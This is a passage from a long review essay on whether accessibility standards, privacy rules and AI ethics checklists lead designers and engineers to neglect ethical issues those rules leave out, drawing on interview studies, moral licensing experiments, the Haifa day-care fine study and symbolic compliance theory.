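John behaved much as critics predict when he recognised a privacy problem outside his assigned task and decided that it was not his to solve. But he limited his responsibility to what his contract covered, and the researchers mention no privacy review that he had passed and could have relied on. An agency that bills for a fixed amount of time gives its staff a reason to stop looking for problems, whether or not they have a checklist.

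John didn't treat the law as the whole of ethics either. He objected to one feature because it violated HIPAA, the American health privacy law, but he also acknowledged that something might "just emotionally" not sit well with him. He tried to use his position to turn down projects that took advantage of minorities or poor people. He applied his own moral limits when choosing projects, but largely set them aside once a contract was signed.

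James, who led a design team at another agency, considered far more than Martha did, and he too had no ethics checklist that the researchers mention. He read about psychology and biology to understand how products affect people, and he taught his younger designers that the agency did not use fear to persuade. One client wanted to get users excited about certain features during a trial and then reveal that they had to pay for them. James accepted that a business may withhold some features, but he called this plan "dangerous" to users and decided to hold a meeting with the client about prices. (In one passage of their discussion, the researchers swap John's and James's names, but the case descriptions are clear.)

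Workplaces without a checklist can evidently differ a great deal, so comparing one team that uses a checklist with one that does not might show little more than the kind of difference seen between James and Martha.

The 2020 interviews suggest that a working method can also give designers confidence in the ethics of their product. Most of the eleven practitioners described user research as key, and usability testing had a similar standing. Chivukula and colleagues inferred an unstated assumption that doing research and acting on it would lead to a more desirable product, though they quote nobody who said that user research made a product ethical. The assumption may hold for a confusing menu, but it is less likely to hold for a recruitment site that reads unsent messages, because users cannot complain to a researcher about something they do not know is happening.

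### Policy as a limit and a source of authority

In the 2021 study, Chivukula and colleagues looked for "identity claims", statements in which people describe who they are at work. They found eight, including "I am a learner", "I am an activist" and "I am a policy follower". Policy followers tried to act within the rules of the law, their employer or their profession. One cited legal limits on how long a company may keep personal data, and another cited the documents that American regulators require before they approve certain products.

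An engineering manager in the study did not want to disrupt a system that they believed already contained a series of ethical checkpoints. This is close to substitution, because someone who trusts the checkpoints to catch everything has no reason to look further. But the manager also said that everybody had a responsibility to do things right, "even if you have all the policies in place".

The study's evidence on product managers is just as mixed. Chivukula and colleagues write that product managers "reified ethics in terms of policies", meaning that they treated ethics as a set of rules to apply. The only current product manager among the participants described knowing the company's compliance obligations as part of the job. But this participant also looked for more knowledge when the company's policies seemed insufficient, and had been selective about which companies to work for. One person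 can make several identity claims, so people who call themselves policy followers may do much more than follow policy.

Rules also gave people authority they otherwise lacked. A software developer explained that when he tells colleagues a password needs a certain number of characters, they ask who he is to say so, but they listen if he can cite a guideline that requires it. The researchers also noticed that people did not feel able to raise a concern when no guideline covered it and their profession had no ready language for it.

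This is a cost of relying on rules, but it differs from substitution. A designer who worries about a matter outside the guidelines has noticed the problem and feels some responsibility for it, but has no guideline to cite in a meeting. A rule on that matter might help the designer, but removing the password rule would not.

The developer with the password example may have come nearest of the participants to treating one value as ethics. He shared articles with his team about companies that hackers had broken into and how this affected their reputations. The researchers quote him on teaching "the importance of [ethics]" by describing what happens without security, but they inserted the word "ethics", and he may have been talking only about security.

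A UX designer in the same study gave her colleagues a lunchtime talk on data privacy from a legal standpoint. She wanted to follow it with one on ethics and dark patterns, which are interface designs that trick people into choices they would not otherwise make. She chose privacy as a first step because she wanted her colleagues to find the subject interesting rather than frightening. The paper does not record whether she gave the second talk or whether anyone changed their work.

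A software engineer who had worked for an oil and gas company felt uneasy about it and compensated in another part of her life, by reducing her own carbon footprint wherever she could. This reverses the order of moral licensing, because her unease came before the good deeds. They may have made the job easier to bear, but she did not say that they settled the matter, and no standard or checklist was involved.

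### Accessibility as the specialists' job

If accessibility work makes people feel that they have met their ethical duty, the effect should be clearest in people who have done such work. One participant in the 2021 interviews, a UX generalist with two years' experience, had earned accessibility badges on the employer's training platform and expected an assessment of whether their work reflected the training. The participant had also attended workshops on design ethics, and kept a record of points that managers had not acted on so that the team could return to them later.

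On projects without ethical checks, the same participant found it hard to speak up and said a lot was "outside of our reach anyway". Low rank seems to have limited this designer more than satisfaction with the badges did. More checks would probably have given them more chances to object.

In *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) studied accessibility at the large technology company where they all worked. They interviewed 25 people who had worked on generative AI products, including data scientists, safety analysts, product managers and UX researchers, for an hour each. Participants described past projects and pointed out where disability had come up or might have been relevant.

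The company had two sets of rules. Its accessibility guidelines resembled WCAG, with required and optional criteria that described specific faults and how to fix them. Each team was generally responsible for checking its own product against them. The responsible AI guidelines were newer and more general, and they were still changing during the interviews. A central team usually carried out the responsible AI reviews. Products had to meet both sets of rules before launch unless senior leaders approved an exception.

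People outside accessibility roles generally knew little about how the company handled accessibility. A research manager estimated that 80% of the UX researchers, UX engineers and others on his project had no experience with it. One voice product was close to launch without the captions that company rules required, and the discovery caused a panic. The team's UX manager said this happened because nobody had the job of reminding people.

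The responsible AI reviews often left out disability. A safety analyst said that testers concentrated on gender, race and religion but "never focused on disability". Another analyst worked with a team whose software detected people in images and videos. The team had compared the software's performance across skin tones, genders and ages, but seemed confused when the analyst asked about people with disabilities or physical differences.

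These findings are evidence against the idea that those teams treated accessibility as their whole ethical responsibility. To do so, people would have to see accessibility as their own ethical duty and believe they had fulfilled it. Many at this company left it to specialists, whom they sometimes could not find after layoffs and reorganisations, and some products did not meet the basic requirements. A team there that wanted to show it had behaved ethically would more naturally have pointed to its responsible AI review.

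The greater risk was that a responsible AI review would make a product look ethically sound when disabled people could not use it. One safety analyst admitted that reviewers had not told teams to check that certain new products worked with a screen reader. This fits the critics' claim that a list narrows attention, though this list covered race and gender and left out accessibility. But the study has no comparison group. Without the reviews, the teams might not have tested their products on any group, and the analyst who asked about disability thought that people tend to think of race and gender first anyway.

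Neither set of rules clearly covered some harms to disabled people. The research manager had tried an image generator that depicted disabled people as angry old men in wheelchairs. The accessibility guidelines covered faults such as missing captions but had little on stereotypes. The responsible AI guidelines seemed a better fit, but participants were often unsure which process applied, and the company generally had no way to decide. Moharana and colleagues add that WCAG gives no guidance on the accessibility of an AI model's output or on how the model represents disabled people. A product could therefore have passed an accessibility check without the company having met all its responsibilities, even to disabled users.

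In one case, accessibility conflicted with a company's responsible AI policy. A team wanted to use AI to answer blind people's questions about images, but a safety filter blocked sexual and other content the company considered inappropriate, even though sighted users could still see it. The analyst who reviewed the product thought the company should depart from the policy because blind users would otherwise get less than everyone else. Someone who regarded complying with the policy as their whole ethical responsibility would have had no reason to object.

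The paper's table of participants shows that 12 of the 25 had worked on accessibility projects. Ten of those 12 had also worked on responsible AI, compared with nine of the 13 without accessibility experience. If accessibility work confined people to a single value, one might expect the first group to have less experience of responsible AI. However, the sample is tiny and the researchers picked participants for the variety of their jobs, so the figures can't be generalized to the whole company.

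The participants may also have cared more than most of their colleagues. They volunteered for the study, some through discussion groups on accessibility, and one safety analyst signed up to say that the company needed to do better. Nobody asked them whether meeting the accessibility guidelines would fulfill their other duties, so the study cannot rule out that some of the company's accessibility specialists believed it would.

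Moharana and colleagues cite earlier studies of web professionals, product designers and UX experts that linked low adherence to accessibility standards with confusing guidelines and a lack of time, training and support from managers. They also cite research that found companies take up accessibility for economic, social and technical reasons, such as reaching more customers, showing social commitment and improving the site's design. Companies with economic or technical motives may not regard accessibility as an ethical matter.

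### Why privacy comes first in surveys

If designers and engineers treat one value as their whole ethical responsibility, it is more likely to be privacy than accessibility. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found four surveys that compared how highly practitioners prioritized different responsible AI values. Privacy ranked first in all four.

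The surveys differed on what came next. Two, from 2022 and 2023, found that practitioners also gave fairness and transparency a high priority. In the two from 2024 and 2025, those values ranked below reliability, safety, accountability and accessibility. Deng and colleagues attributed this to differences in setting and sampling. The later two surveys at least show that some practitioners count accessibility among the values of responsible AI, unlike many of the teams that Moharana and colleagues studied.

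Putting one value first is different from treating it as one's whole ethical responsibility. Two engineers might rate several values from 1 to 5 for importance, with one giving privacy 5 and everything else 4, and the other giving privacy 5 and everything else 1. Both rank privacy first, but only the second resembles the person critics describe. Even then, privacy work may not have caused the second engineer's low ratings, since that engineer may never have cared about the other values. To detect substitution, a survey would have to measure how much weight people give other values before and after they complete a privacy assessment.

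In the 2022 survey, a representative sample of Americans gave privacy, transparency and accountability more weight than AI practitioners did. Few of those Americans had probably ever had to complete a privacy assessment at work, so people can value privacy highly for reasons other than compliance.

The law seems to have directed practitioners' attention. Deng and colleagues link privacy's top ranking to the strong influence of privacy regulation. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work, and privacy was the main concern they raised, because of the GDPR and a similar Californian law. Critics could see this as a sign that people notice the value backed by law and overlook the others.

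The comparison between countries, however, suggests that a privacy law does not crowd out other values. The review found that European practitioners, who have worked under the GDPR since 2018, were consistently more aware of responsible AI than others. Many traced their familiarity with its concepts, particularly privacy and security, to that law. But Europe differs in other ways, such as Germany's works councils and Norway's tradition of involving users in design, and people who know about a value do not always act on it.

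### Who practitioners hold responsible

Many practitioners also said they did little about an ethical problem because they thought it was at least partly someone else's responsibility. In *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 people in Australia for an average of 48 minutes, seven each from companies, the public sector and universities. These practitioners assigned responsibility to the powerful organisations that set the terms of a project, the users who decide what to do with the product, and AI systems that develop beyond their makers' control. They accepted some responsibility themselves, but thought they had limited freedom to act on it.

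The Australians looked to conventions, written codes and people in authority for guidance on ethical decisions, but they also spoke of their own moral convictions and the freedom their technical expertise gave them. Orr and Davis see them as mediators who defer to outside bodies on broad aims, then make many of the choices that turn those aims into a product. Practitioners therefore still have ethical decisions to make when someone else has written the rules.

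UX practitioners divided responsibility in a similar way. John's agency had hired consultants to help it act ethically, which allowed him to keep some distance from the question. In the 2020 interviews, most participants thought that the real responsibility for further education about ethics lay with their managers, and many felt that they already knew enough to make informed decisions. Buwert fears that codes of ethics produce this kind of self-assurance. Chivukula and colleagues do not trace it to a code or a standard, so it may simply come from practitioners seeing themselves as the people who speak for users. One design manager mocked that idea, saying that nothing about designers made them more moral than product managers, salespeople or marketers.

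At the company that Moharana and colleagues studied, teams passed responsibility for accessibility itself to one another. The UX manager of a software product recalled the hardware team asking who would fix an accessibility problem and her own team replying, "it's not us." She compared the problem to a hot potato. The research manager said that in all his recent accessibility projects he had run into the question of who would pay for the research, the data and the staff.

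Passing responsibility on can look the same as substitution, because in both cases nobody acts. But a designer who feels finished after passing an accessibility check believes the team's duty is done, while one who leaves fairness to the responsible AI team believes the duty remains and others are handling it. A researcher could distinguish the two by telling each designer that nobody is working on fairness. This should worry the designer who was relying on the responsible AI team, but it gives the other no new reason to worry.

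The UX manager who took on her product's accessibility work reacted as the second designer should. When she started on the new AI product, its requirements did not mention accessibility and nobody was really assigned to it. She added the company's mandatory accessibility rules to the requirements, found another team to help with testing, and kept reminding her colleagues for about six months. In the end, she thought, people grew tired of hearing about it, and the company created a formal role for the work.

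## Why might meeting a standard stop people from looking further?

Critics suspect that many people feel their work is finished once they have passed a check, though the UX manager who spent six months reminding colleagues about accessibility plainly did not. Four explanations from psychology, philosophy and the sociology of law might account for that feeling. A rival explanation is that people who are short of time or authority would have neglected wider issues anyway.

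| Explanation | Which claim it would support | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Moral licensing | Felt responsibility | Experiments with students and online volunteers |
| Changed framing | Attention | Simulated business decisions and Israeli day-care centres |
| Value capture | Attention | Philosophical argument, with examples such as fitness trackers |
| Symbolic compliance | Reputation | American employers and federal courts |

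Of the four explanations, only symbolic compliance has been studied much in technology companies, mostly through interviews. The other three come from research in other settings. Much of the evidence also concerns behaviour that a rule covers, such as collecting a child on time, whereas substitution concerns what happens to everything the rule leaves out.

### Moral licensing

Moral licensing would explain why a team notices a privacy problem but lets it go because it has already worked on accessibility. According to the theory, a good deed reassures people that they are decent, so they worry less about how a questionable choice will look to others or themselves and feel freer to make it.

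Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, asked 132 Princeton students to pick one of five applicants for a consulting job. The clearly best-qualified applicant was a white woman or a Black man for some students and a white man for the rest. The other four applicants were always white men. The students then read about a different job, either selling cement to building contractors or joining a police force with racist officers, and rated whether it suited one sex or ethnicity better. On a seven-point scale, where 4 was neutral and higher numbers favoured men or white people, students who had been able to pick a woman or a Black man averaged 4.8, while the others averaged 4.4.

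Choosing the best applicant reveals very little about anyone's attitudes, and Monin and Miller called it at most "a molehill's worth of goodwill". The result interests critics of checklists because passing a compulsory accessibility check doesn't reveal much about a team's ethics either, but the team might still take it as proof that it is ethical.

In another of their experiments, students first had the chance to reject sexist statements. Afterwards, men were more willing to favour a man for the cement job, but women were not. A third experiment tested whether the effect depends on someone else knowing about the first answer. Some of its 30 students gave their second answer to a new experimenter who did not know about their first. They averaged 4.8, almost the same as students who had one experimenter throughout (4.9), while those without the chance to pick a Black applicant averaged 4.2.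 Monin and Miller concluded that the good deed works at least partly by changing how people see themselves, though the test was very small, with about ten students per group.

In these experiments both choices concerned prejudice, whereas a designer who does well on accessibility and then neglects privacy has moved from one value to another. The study by Mazar and Zhong is closer to that case. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) describes it as finding that people who had the chance to buy green products later shared less money and stole more.

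Researchers have pooled the experiments several times. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017), in *Moral licensing*, found an average effect of d = 0.32 across 106 results, and an earlier analysis by Blanken and colleagues found 0.31 across 91. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. At 0.31, a randomly chosen person who had done a good deed would behave worse than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

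Averages like these are too high if journals mostly publish experiments that worked. Small experiments give imprecise results, so they reach statistical significance only when the effect they happen to find is large. If the small failures go unpublished, the remaining small studies will show bigger effects than the large ones. One correction fits a line through the results,

d = b0 + b1 × SE

where SE is a study's standard error, or imprecision. The intercept b0 is then an estimate of what a perfectly precise study would find.

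Kuper and Bott first cleaned the data, which listed one effect of about 0.5 as 3.2, and got an average effect of 0.27. The correction based on imprecision reduced this to -0.05, effectively zero. Another method, which estimates how likely a non-significant result is to be published, gave 0.18. They suspected that -0.05 might be too low and 0.18 too high. They cite a replication with 3,134 participants that found an effect of 0.15.

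Newer replications have supported the theory less. For *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024), 22 doctoral students each repeated a licensing study, chosen largely at random, with about two and a half times as many participants as the original. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but only 8% of the repeated ones, including a marginal result. Another 20% of the repeated findings showed the opposite, with good behaviour leading to more good behaviour, and the remaining 72% showed no effect.

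The job-applicant experiment also failed to replicate. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated it with 932 Americans and found an effect close to zero for ethnicity (d = 0.02 to 0.08) and in the opposite direction for gender (-0.50 to -0.38). In two large experiments, Giurge found no sign that endorsing a woman for president made Democrats more willing to favour men.

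These replications took place online, where nobody was watching the participants. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues say they think this is why the replications failed. Across 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, the effect was 0.65 when other people could observe the participants' choices and 0.13 when they could not. After correction for publication bias, the figures were 0.51 and about zero. On this account, earning a good reputation lets people relax a little. But the corrected figure for observed choices rests on only 11 results and 546 people, and plausible values run from 0 to 0.79.

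The latest experiments have produced conflicting results. Galmarini, Gamba and Martínez-Macías (2026), in *Moral Regulation in Sequential Decisions*, found licensing among online participants. Those who had divided money fairly gave less to charity afterwards if they learned that their own choice, rather than chance, had determined what the other person received. Feess, Sarel and Schilling (2026), in *Moral Accounting and Real Effort*, found that an earlier choice affected later behaviour only when people had actively chosen the morally questionable option.

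Moral licensing is therefore too uncertain to support the critics' argument. It is most plausible where others are watching, as in most design teams, where managers and colleagues see the results of an accessibility check. But a team that passes a check because the law requires it may not feel that it has done anything generous. If Galmarini and colleagues are right that people need to feel responsible for the good outcome, compulsory checks should produce less licensing than voluntary ones.

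How people think about a finished check may also matter. Mullen and Monin (2016), in *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, reviewed the research and concluded that people are more likely to ease off when they think concretely about what they have accomplished, and more likely to continue when they think about how their actions connect to their values. A list of ticked boxes encourages concrete thinking, while a team that talked about why blind users matter might be more likely to continue. However, none of the participants in these studies were designers finishing a checklist, and Donnelly and colleagues describe the conditions for each effect as poorly understood.

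Even a real licensing effect may not make things worse overall. UniDistance's *Net effects of moral licensing* describes laboratory experiments in which people who had already donated gave less at the next opportunity, but more in total than people who had the same money and only one opportunity. By analogy, a company with an accessibility standard might do slightly less on privacy than it otherwise would, but more for its users overall.

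Critics also have to get the order of events right. Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012), in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, found that people who expected to do something that might look racist first made an extra effort to seem unprejudiced. A company planning to sell its users' data might likewise publicise its accessibility work first. An outsider could then easily blame the accessibility standard for a sale the company had already planned.

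### When a penalty turns ethics into business

Changing how people frame a decision has an earlier effect than licensing, because they never see an ethical problem. Weber, Kopelman and Messick's *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas* proposes that people facing a decision ask themselves, "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?", and their answer depends on what kind of situation they think it is. If a rule comes with a penalty, they may conclude that they are in a business situation and work out whether compliance is worth the cost. They then have no reason to ask whom the product might hurt.

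In *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) ran three experiments on how penalties affect cooperation. Participants played managers in an industry that had agreed to run expensive equipment to clean toxic gas from its chimneys. Some faced a small fine and a low chance of being caught if they broke the agreement, and others faced no penalty. Those facing the weak penalty cooperated less than those facing none. In the second experiment, participants also reported what kind of decision they thought they were making. Those facing a penalty were more inclined to see it as a business decision, while those facing none were more inclined to see it as an ethical one. The third experiment suggested that people who saw a business decision took the strength of the penalty into account, while those who saw an ethical decision paid it little attention.

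*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a well-known field study, offers similar evidence. It followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four, and a teacher had to stay behind whenever parents came late. From the fifth week, six centres chosen at random charged 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, at a time when a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The table shows the average number of late pickups per centre each week, calculated from the published data.

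| Centres | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During it (weeks 5–16) | After it (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

In the first week of the fine, late pickups at the six centres fell to an average of 6.5 before they began to rise.

One of the explanations that Gneezy and Rustichini develop is more about information than guilt. The contract did not specify what happened to parents who came late, so parents might have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. When the fine was introduced, they learned that the worst likely consequence was a small charge, and they tested this over a few weeks and found that nothing else followed. Removing the fine did not bring back the old uncertainty, so they went on coming late. People often retell the study as one in which parents who had felt bad about keeping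 a teacher waiting now felt that they had paid for the service.

AllTogether's leaders behaved much like these parents when they treated nonconformance with WCAG as a cost the company could afford. A practitioner who thinks of accessibility mainly as a way to avoid being sued sees it the same way. But it is hard to tell from such cases whether the rule changed how people thought or they had always thought that way.

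A later survey casts some doubt on the day-care result. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) asked people to imagine being the parents in the original study. They recruited participants through Amazon's online labour marketplace, according to their 2019 conference abstract. Participants expected to be late less often under the fine, and their expected lateness returned to its earlier level when the fine ended. The researchers found very little evidence that the fine had crowded out social motives. They acknowledged that a survey is not a field experiment, and people may well predict that they would be more punctual than they would be in practice.

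A larger difficulty for critics is that both studies found an effect on the same behavior that was fined. Managers in Tenbrunsel and Messick's factory simulation polluted more when there was a fine for polluting, and parents in Gneezy and Rustichini's study came late more often when there was a fine for lateness. The direct analogy would be a weak accessibility penalty that made websites less accessible. For the substitution claim to hold, the business frame would have to spread from accessibility to matters that carry no penalty, such as how much data a form collects. That spread is a guess until someone tests it, perhaps by adding an unregulated privacy choice to the factory simulation and seeing whether people who faced a fine for pollution handled that choice worse.

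### When the score becomes the goal

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a slower process in *Value Capture* (2024). A person starts with values that are rich, subtle or still developing. They enter a setting, often a workplace or an app, that offers a simplified version of those values, usually as a number. In time the simplified version takes over their motives and reasoning. Someone buys a fitness tracker to be healthier and ends up caring about step counts. A student who wanted an interesting legal education chooses a school by its ranking.

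Nguyen argues that scores are attractive because they are clear. People can use a score to settle whether they are doing well, compare it with other people's, and show it to a manager. Large institutions need measures that people can understand without knowing the circumstances, so they leave out detail that only makes sense locally. A person who adopts such a measure as a personal goal accepts a value designed for someone else's purposes.

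A design team that wants disabled people to be able to use its shopping site might adopt a conformance score as its goal, such as the number out of 100 that Google's Lighthouse tool calculates from automated accessibility tests. At first the score helps designers find missing labels and fix low contrast. Then they begin to choose tasks by how many points each will add. A false description of a picture adds as many points as a true one, so nobody spends time getting descriptions right. The team also stops arranging afternoons to watch a blind customer try to pay, because these add no points. Eventually, when someone asks whether the site is accessible, a designer answers "97" without noticing that the score doesn't establish whether disabled people can use it.

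If people care only about the score, they have no reason to look for anything that cannot change it, which would support the claim about attention. This differs from moral licensing, in which a designer still values privacy but feels entitled to neglect it for a while. It also differs from ordinary pressure, because a designer who chases the score for a bonus may still believe that accessibility means something more. One way to tell whether a team's values have changed or it is only responding to pressure would be to remove the bonus and the reporting requirement, and see whether the team goes back to testing with blind customers.

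The team in this example first loses a fuller idea of accessibility. The score could replace ethics as a whole only if people treated "97 for accessibility" as "97 for ethics", which is less likely because the measure is named for accessibility. A single score for responsible AI, combining fairness, privacy and safety, would be more dangerous in this respect, because its name covers everything the team might otherwise have worried about.

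Nguyen makes a philosophical argument with examples but no experiments. Nguyen also assumes that people had richer values to begin with. But many people at the company Moharana and colleagues studied knew little about accessibility. A crude score would have had little to displace there, and might have given some of them their first reason to think about disabled users.

### Procedures that courts accept

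The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied organisations more than the people inside them. She set out her theory of symbolic compliance in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) and developed it in *Working Law* (2016). Her main example is American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination at work but left largely unclear what employers had to do. Employers responded with visible measures, such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these measures from firm to firm, presenting them as what the law required.

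Judges then had to decide whether particular employers had discriminated. Because discrimination is hard to observe, they increasingly treated the policies and procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether the procedures worked. Employers had by then helped to define the law that governed them, which Edelman called "legal endogeneity".

She had better data than most people who borrow her theory. Her 1992 paper used a survey of 346 organisations. Later, she and her colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' procedures. Judges were most likely to defer when the person suing had little power. In 1998 the Supreme Court made part of this pattern law. It allowed employers to defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable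 care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures provided.

If technology companies behave the same way, a certificate or completed assessment could satisfy regulators and customers without any change to the product, which would support the claim about reputation. The legal scholar Ari Waldman has applied the theory to privacy law, partly by interviewing people who work in technology.

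Edelman's theory depends on the law being vague, however, and WCAG is precise enough that the FTC could challenge accessiBe's claims of compliance. A company has much more room for symbolic compliance where the law requires "fairness" or "appropriate safeguards" and there is no agreed test for either. Her theory may therefore strengthen the case for precise standards more than it weakens it.

Visible procedures can also do some good. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, examined 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training and diversity evaluations for managers did least to increase the share of white women and of Black women and men in management. Giving somebody responsibility for diversity, such as through a staff position or a task force, brought the broadest gains. An outsider could not have known from the list of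 programmes alone which of them would matter.

Edelman's court cases also concern only one duty. Judges accepted an anti-discrimination policy as evidence about discrimination, but not as evidence that the employer kept honest accounts or safe factories. The claim about reputation needs cases closer to the second kind, in which people treat compliance with one duty as evidence of compliance with another.

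### Too little time or authority

All four explanations assume that people would have looked further if the standard had not stopped them. They may instead have been too busy. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 seminary students, one at a time, to give a short talk in another building. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students who had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who thought they were just on time and 10% of those who thought they were late. Half of the students were about to talk on the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no significant difference to whether they helped.

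Darley and Batson thought some of the hurried students had not realized that the man might need their help. Lack of time can therefore produce the narrow attention that critics blame on checklists, even without a checklist. The experiment was small and studied seminary students rather than design teams, but release dates put many teams under similar time pressure.

Lack of authority has similar effects, as it did for Martha, whose product managers chose the features, and for John, who kept to his contract. People in these positions may explain a decision they did not control by saying the product passed its review, because that is the most comfortable explanation.

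Critics can also argue that meeting a standard uses up the time a team needs to look further, however its members feel about their duties. Suppose a team has 40 hours before release for anything beyond basic function, and checking its pages against WCAG takes 35 of them. That leaves five hours for privacy. Defenders would reply that if managers would otherwise have spent the 35 hours on new features, the standard took no time from privacy.

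Researchers could separate these possibilities by having some teams do an accessibility check and others a dull task, and giving half of each group a generous deadline and the other half a tight one. All the teams would need the same power to change the product. If lack of time is the whole explanation, teams with the generous deadline should find and fix a hidden privacy problem equally often, whichever task they did first. If the accessibility check makes people stop looking, the teams that completed it should do worse even with the generous deadline.

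## What have studies of checklists in AI teams found?

Researchers have run hardly any experiments of this kind on AI teams. Most have asked practitioners what they think of checklists, and a few have watched teams use ethics tools. Practitioners' predictions are useful but can be wrong. They may underestimate colleagues they expect to tick boxes thoughtlessly, or be too hopeful that a checklist will make speaking up easier.

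People use "box-ticking" for two failures. A team may tick an item without doing the work, for instance by recording that it tested for bias after glancing at one chart. Or it may complete every item properly but ignore whatever the list leaves out, which is substitution. Studies of AI teams cover careless ticking far more than substitution.

### A checklist designed with practitioners

The best-known study is *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020). Several organisations had already published AI ethics checklists, but few had involved the people meant to use them. Most of the checklists consisted of yes-or-no questions, which the researchers thought made complicated decisions look like simple compliance. They worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a better checklist.

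The researchers began with 14 interviews about how teams dealt with fairness and what they wanted from a checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues wrote a first draft of the checklist. Thirty-eight practitioners then commented on it in 27 workshops of 90 minutes each. They stuck notes beside items they wanted to change, and coloured dots beside those their teams would find especially easy or difficult. In the second round, they also reacted to storyboards (comic-like sketches) of teams using the checklist well or badly. The researchers revised the draft after each round.

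The finished *AI Fairness Checklist* follows a product through six stages.

| Stage | What the team should do | When it might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Envision | Decide what the system is for, whom it affects and whether to build it | Meetings to approve a product |
| Define | Choose the data, the design and the criteria for fairness | Design reviews |
| Prototype | Build a trial version, document its limits, measure it against the criteria and test it with users | Go or no-go discussions |
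| Build | Repeat the measurements and user tests on the version for release | Reviews before shipping |
| Launch | Set up ways to handle complaints and to withdraw the system | The last review before launch |
| Evolve | Watch for new problems and revise the system | Regular product reviews |

At the first stage, the team should "consider whether the system should exist". Suppose a company wants software that ranks job applicants. To answer seriously, the team would have to compare the software with alternatives, such as recruiters reading applications with names removed, and include someone who could cancel the project. If the team finds a likely harm that it cannot reduce, it should write down why and "consider aborting development".

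At the second stage, the team defines its fairness criteria, including how much deviation from them it will accept. The checklist doesn't give a number, so the team has to choose one, along with which groups to compare and what to measure. If 1,000 qualified men and 200 qualified women apply, and the software shortlists 600 of the men and 100 of the women, it has picked 60% of the men and 50% of the women, a gap of ten percentage points. A team that had set a limit of five points would have to change the software or explain why it could not. Without a limit, the team could decide afterwards that the gap was acceptable.

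Under a later item, teams should test with different groups of users "even if the system satisfies the fairness criteria". The stated reason is that a system can harm people in ways the criteria don't cover. The recruitment software might treat men and women alike but give low marks to applicants who stammer in a recorded interview. The team would probably discover this only if it invited such applicants to try the software and looked at their results separately. Within fairness, at least, this item guards against stopping as soon as the system meets the criteria.

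The checklist also goes a little beyond fairness, with prompts about human rights, uses the company should prohibit, and meaningful consent from people whose data the team collects. Its list of characteristics to consider includes disability, so the checklist might have helped the reviewers in Moharana and colleagues' study who concentrated on gender, race and religion. But completing the items "will not guarantee fairness", according to its introduction. A team could also complete every item and still keep personal data for too long.

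### What practitioners predicted in 2020

The practitioners whom Madaio and colleagues interviewed mostly dealt with fairness by chance. An engineer would notice something odd and talk to whoever sat nearby. People who raised concerns often saw that they were slowing everyone down, and one described being "the annoying squeaky wheel". A designer said it was easy for senior staff to tell juniors to do the ethical thing without worrying about their careers. Like the Danish designers who relied on gut feeling, these teams might not have had a thoughtful discussion without a checklist.

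Most participants liked the idea of a checklist. They hoped it would make fairness an official part of the job, because when time runs short "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes". They also hoped it would protect people who spoke up. One designer wanted everybody to have a "big red button", an idea borrowed from software security, without being labelled as troublemakers.

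Several participants had doubts. A data scientist or machine-learning engineer expected highly procedural processes to produce "really procedural understandings of fairness" and thought that companies rewarded product managers for looking as if they had done the right thing. A product manager feared that teams would game any checklist item about whether they had met a certain number.

That product manager also complained that time spent on fairness work was hard to justify because it did not improve any of the main figures by which the company judged its teams. Another imagined a vice-president receiving a quarterly list that rated each product manager green, yellow or red on fairness. Nguyen's account of value capture describes the danger of such a score, but the people who feared one could see that they might need it to get resources.

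To address the fear that teams would game their checklist, Madaio and colleagues left out targets and used words such as "scrutinize", which they hoped would start discussions. This makes the checklist harder to cheat but also harder to enforce. Anyone can calculate whether grey text on a white background reaches a contrast ratio of 4.5 to 1, but there is no similar way to prove that a team has failed to scrutinize its plans, so a manager in a hurry can accept a weak answer.

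Two participants based their views on checklists they had seen at work. One remembered people who thought they could tick off a security checklist, "and then I'm good!", and said those people were wrong. The other, a product manager, said that with an accessibility checklist, it didn't matter if only one person asked for a review. The manager said accessibility checks had gained force over the years: "for a while teams wouldn't block shipping and now they definitely block shipping".

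These recollections are brief and unverified, but they are closer to evidence of how checklists are used than the predictions are. A checklist apparently gave people false confidence in one workplace and real authority in another. The accessibility example supports the main argument for standards, that people act on a clear requirement. It does not show whether the teams that delayed a product over accessibility became more or less willing to delay one over privacy.

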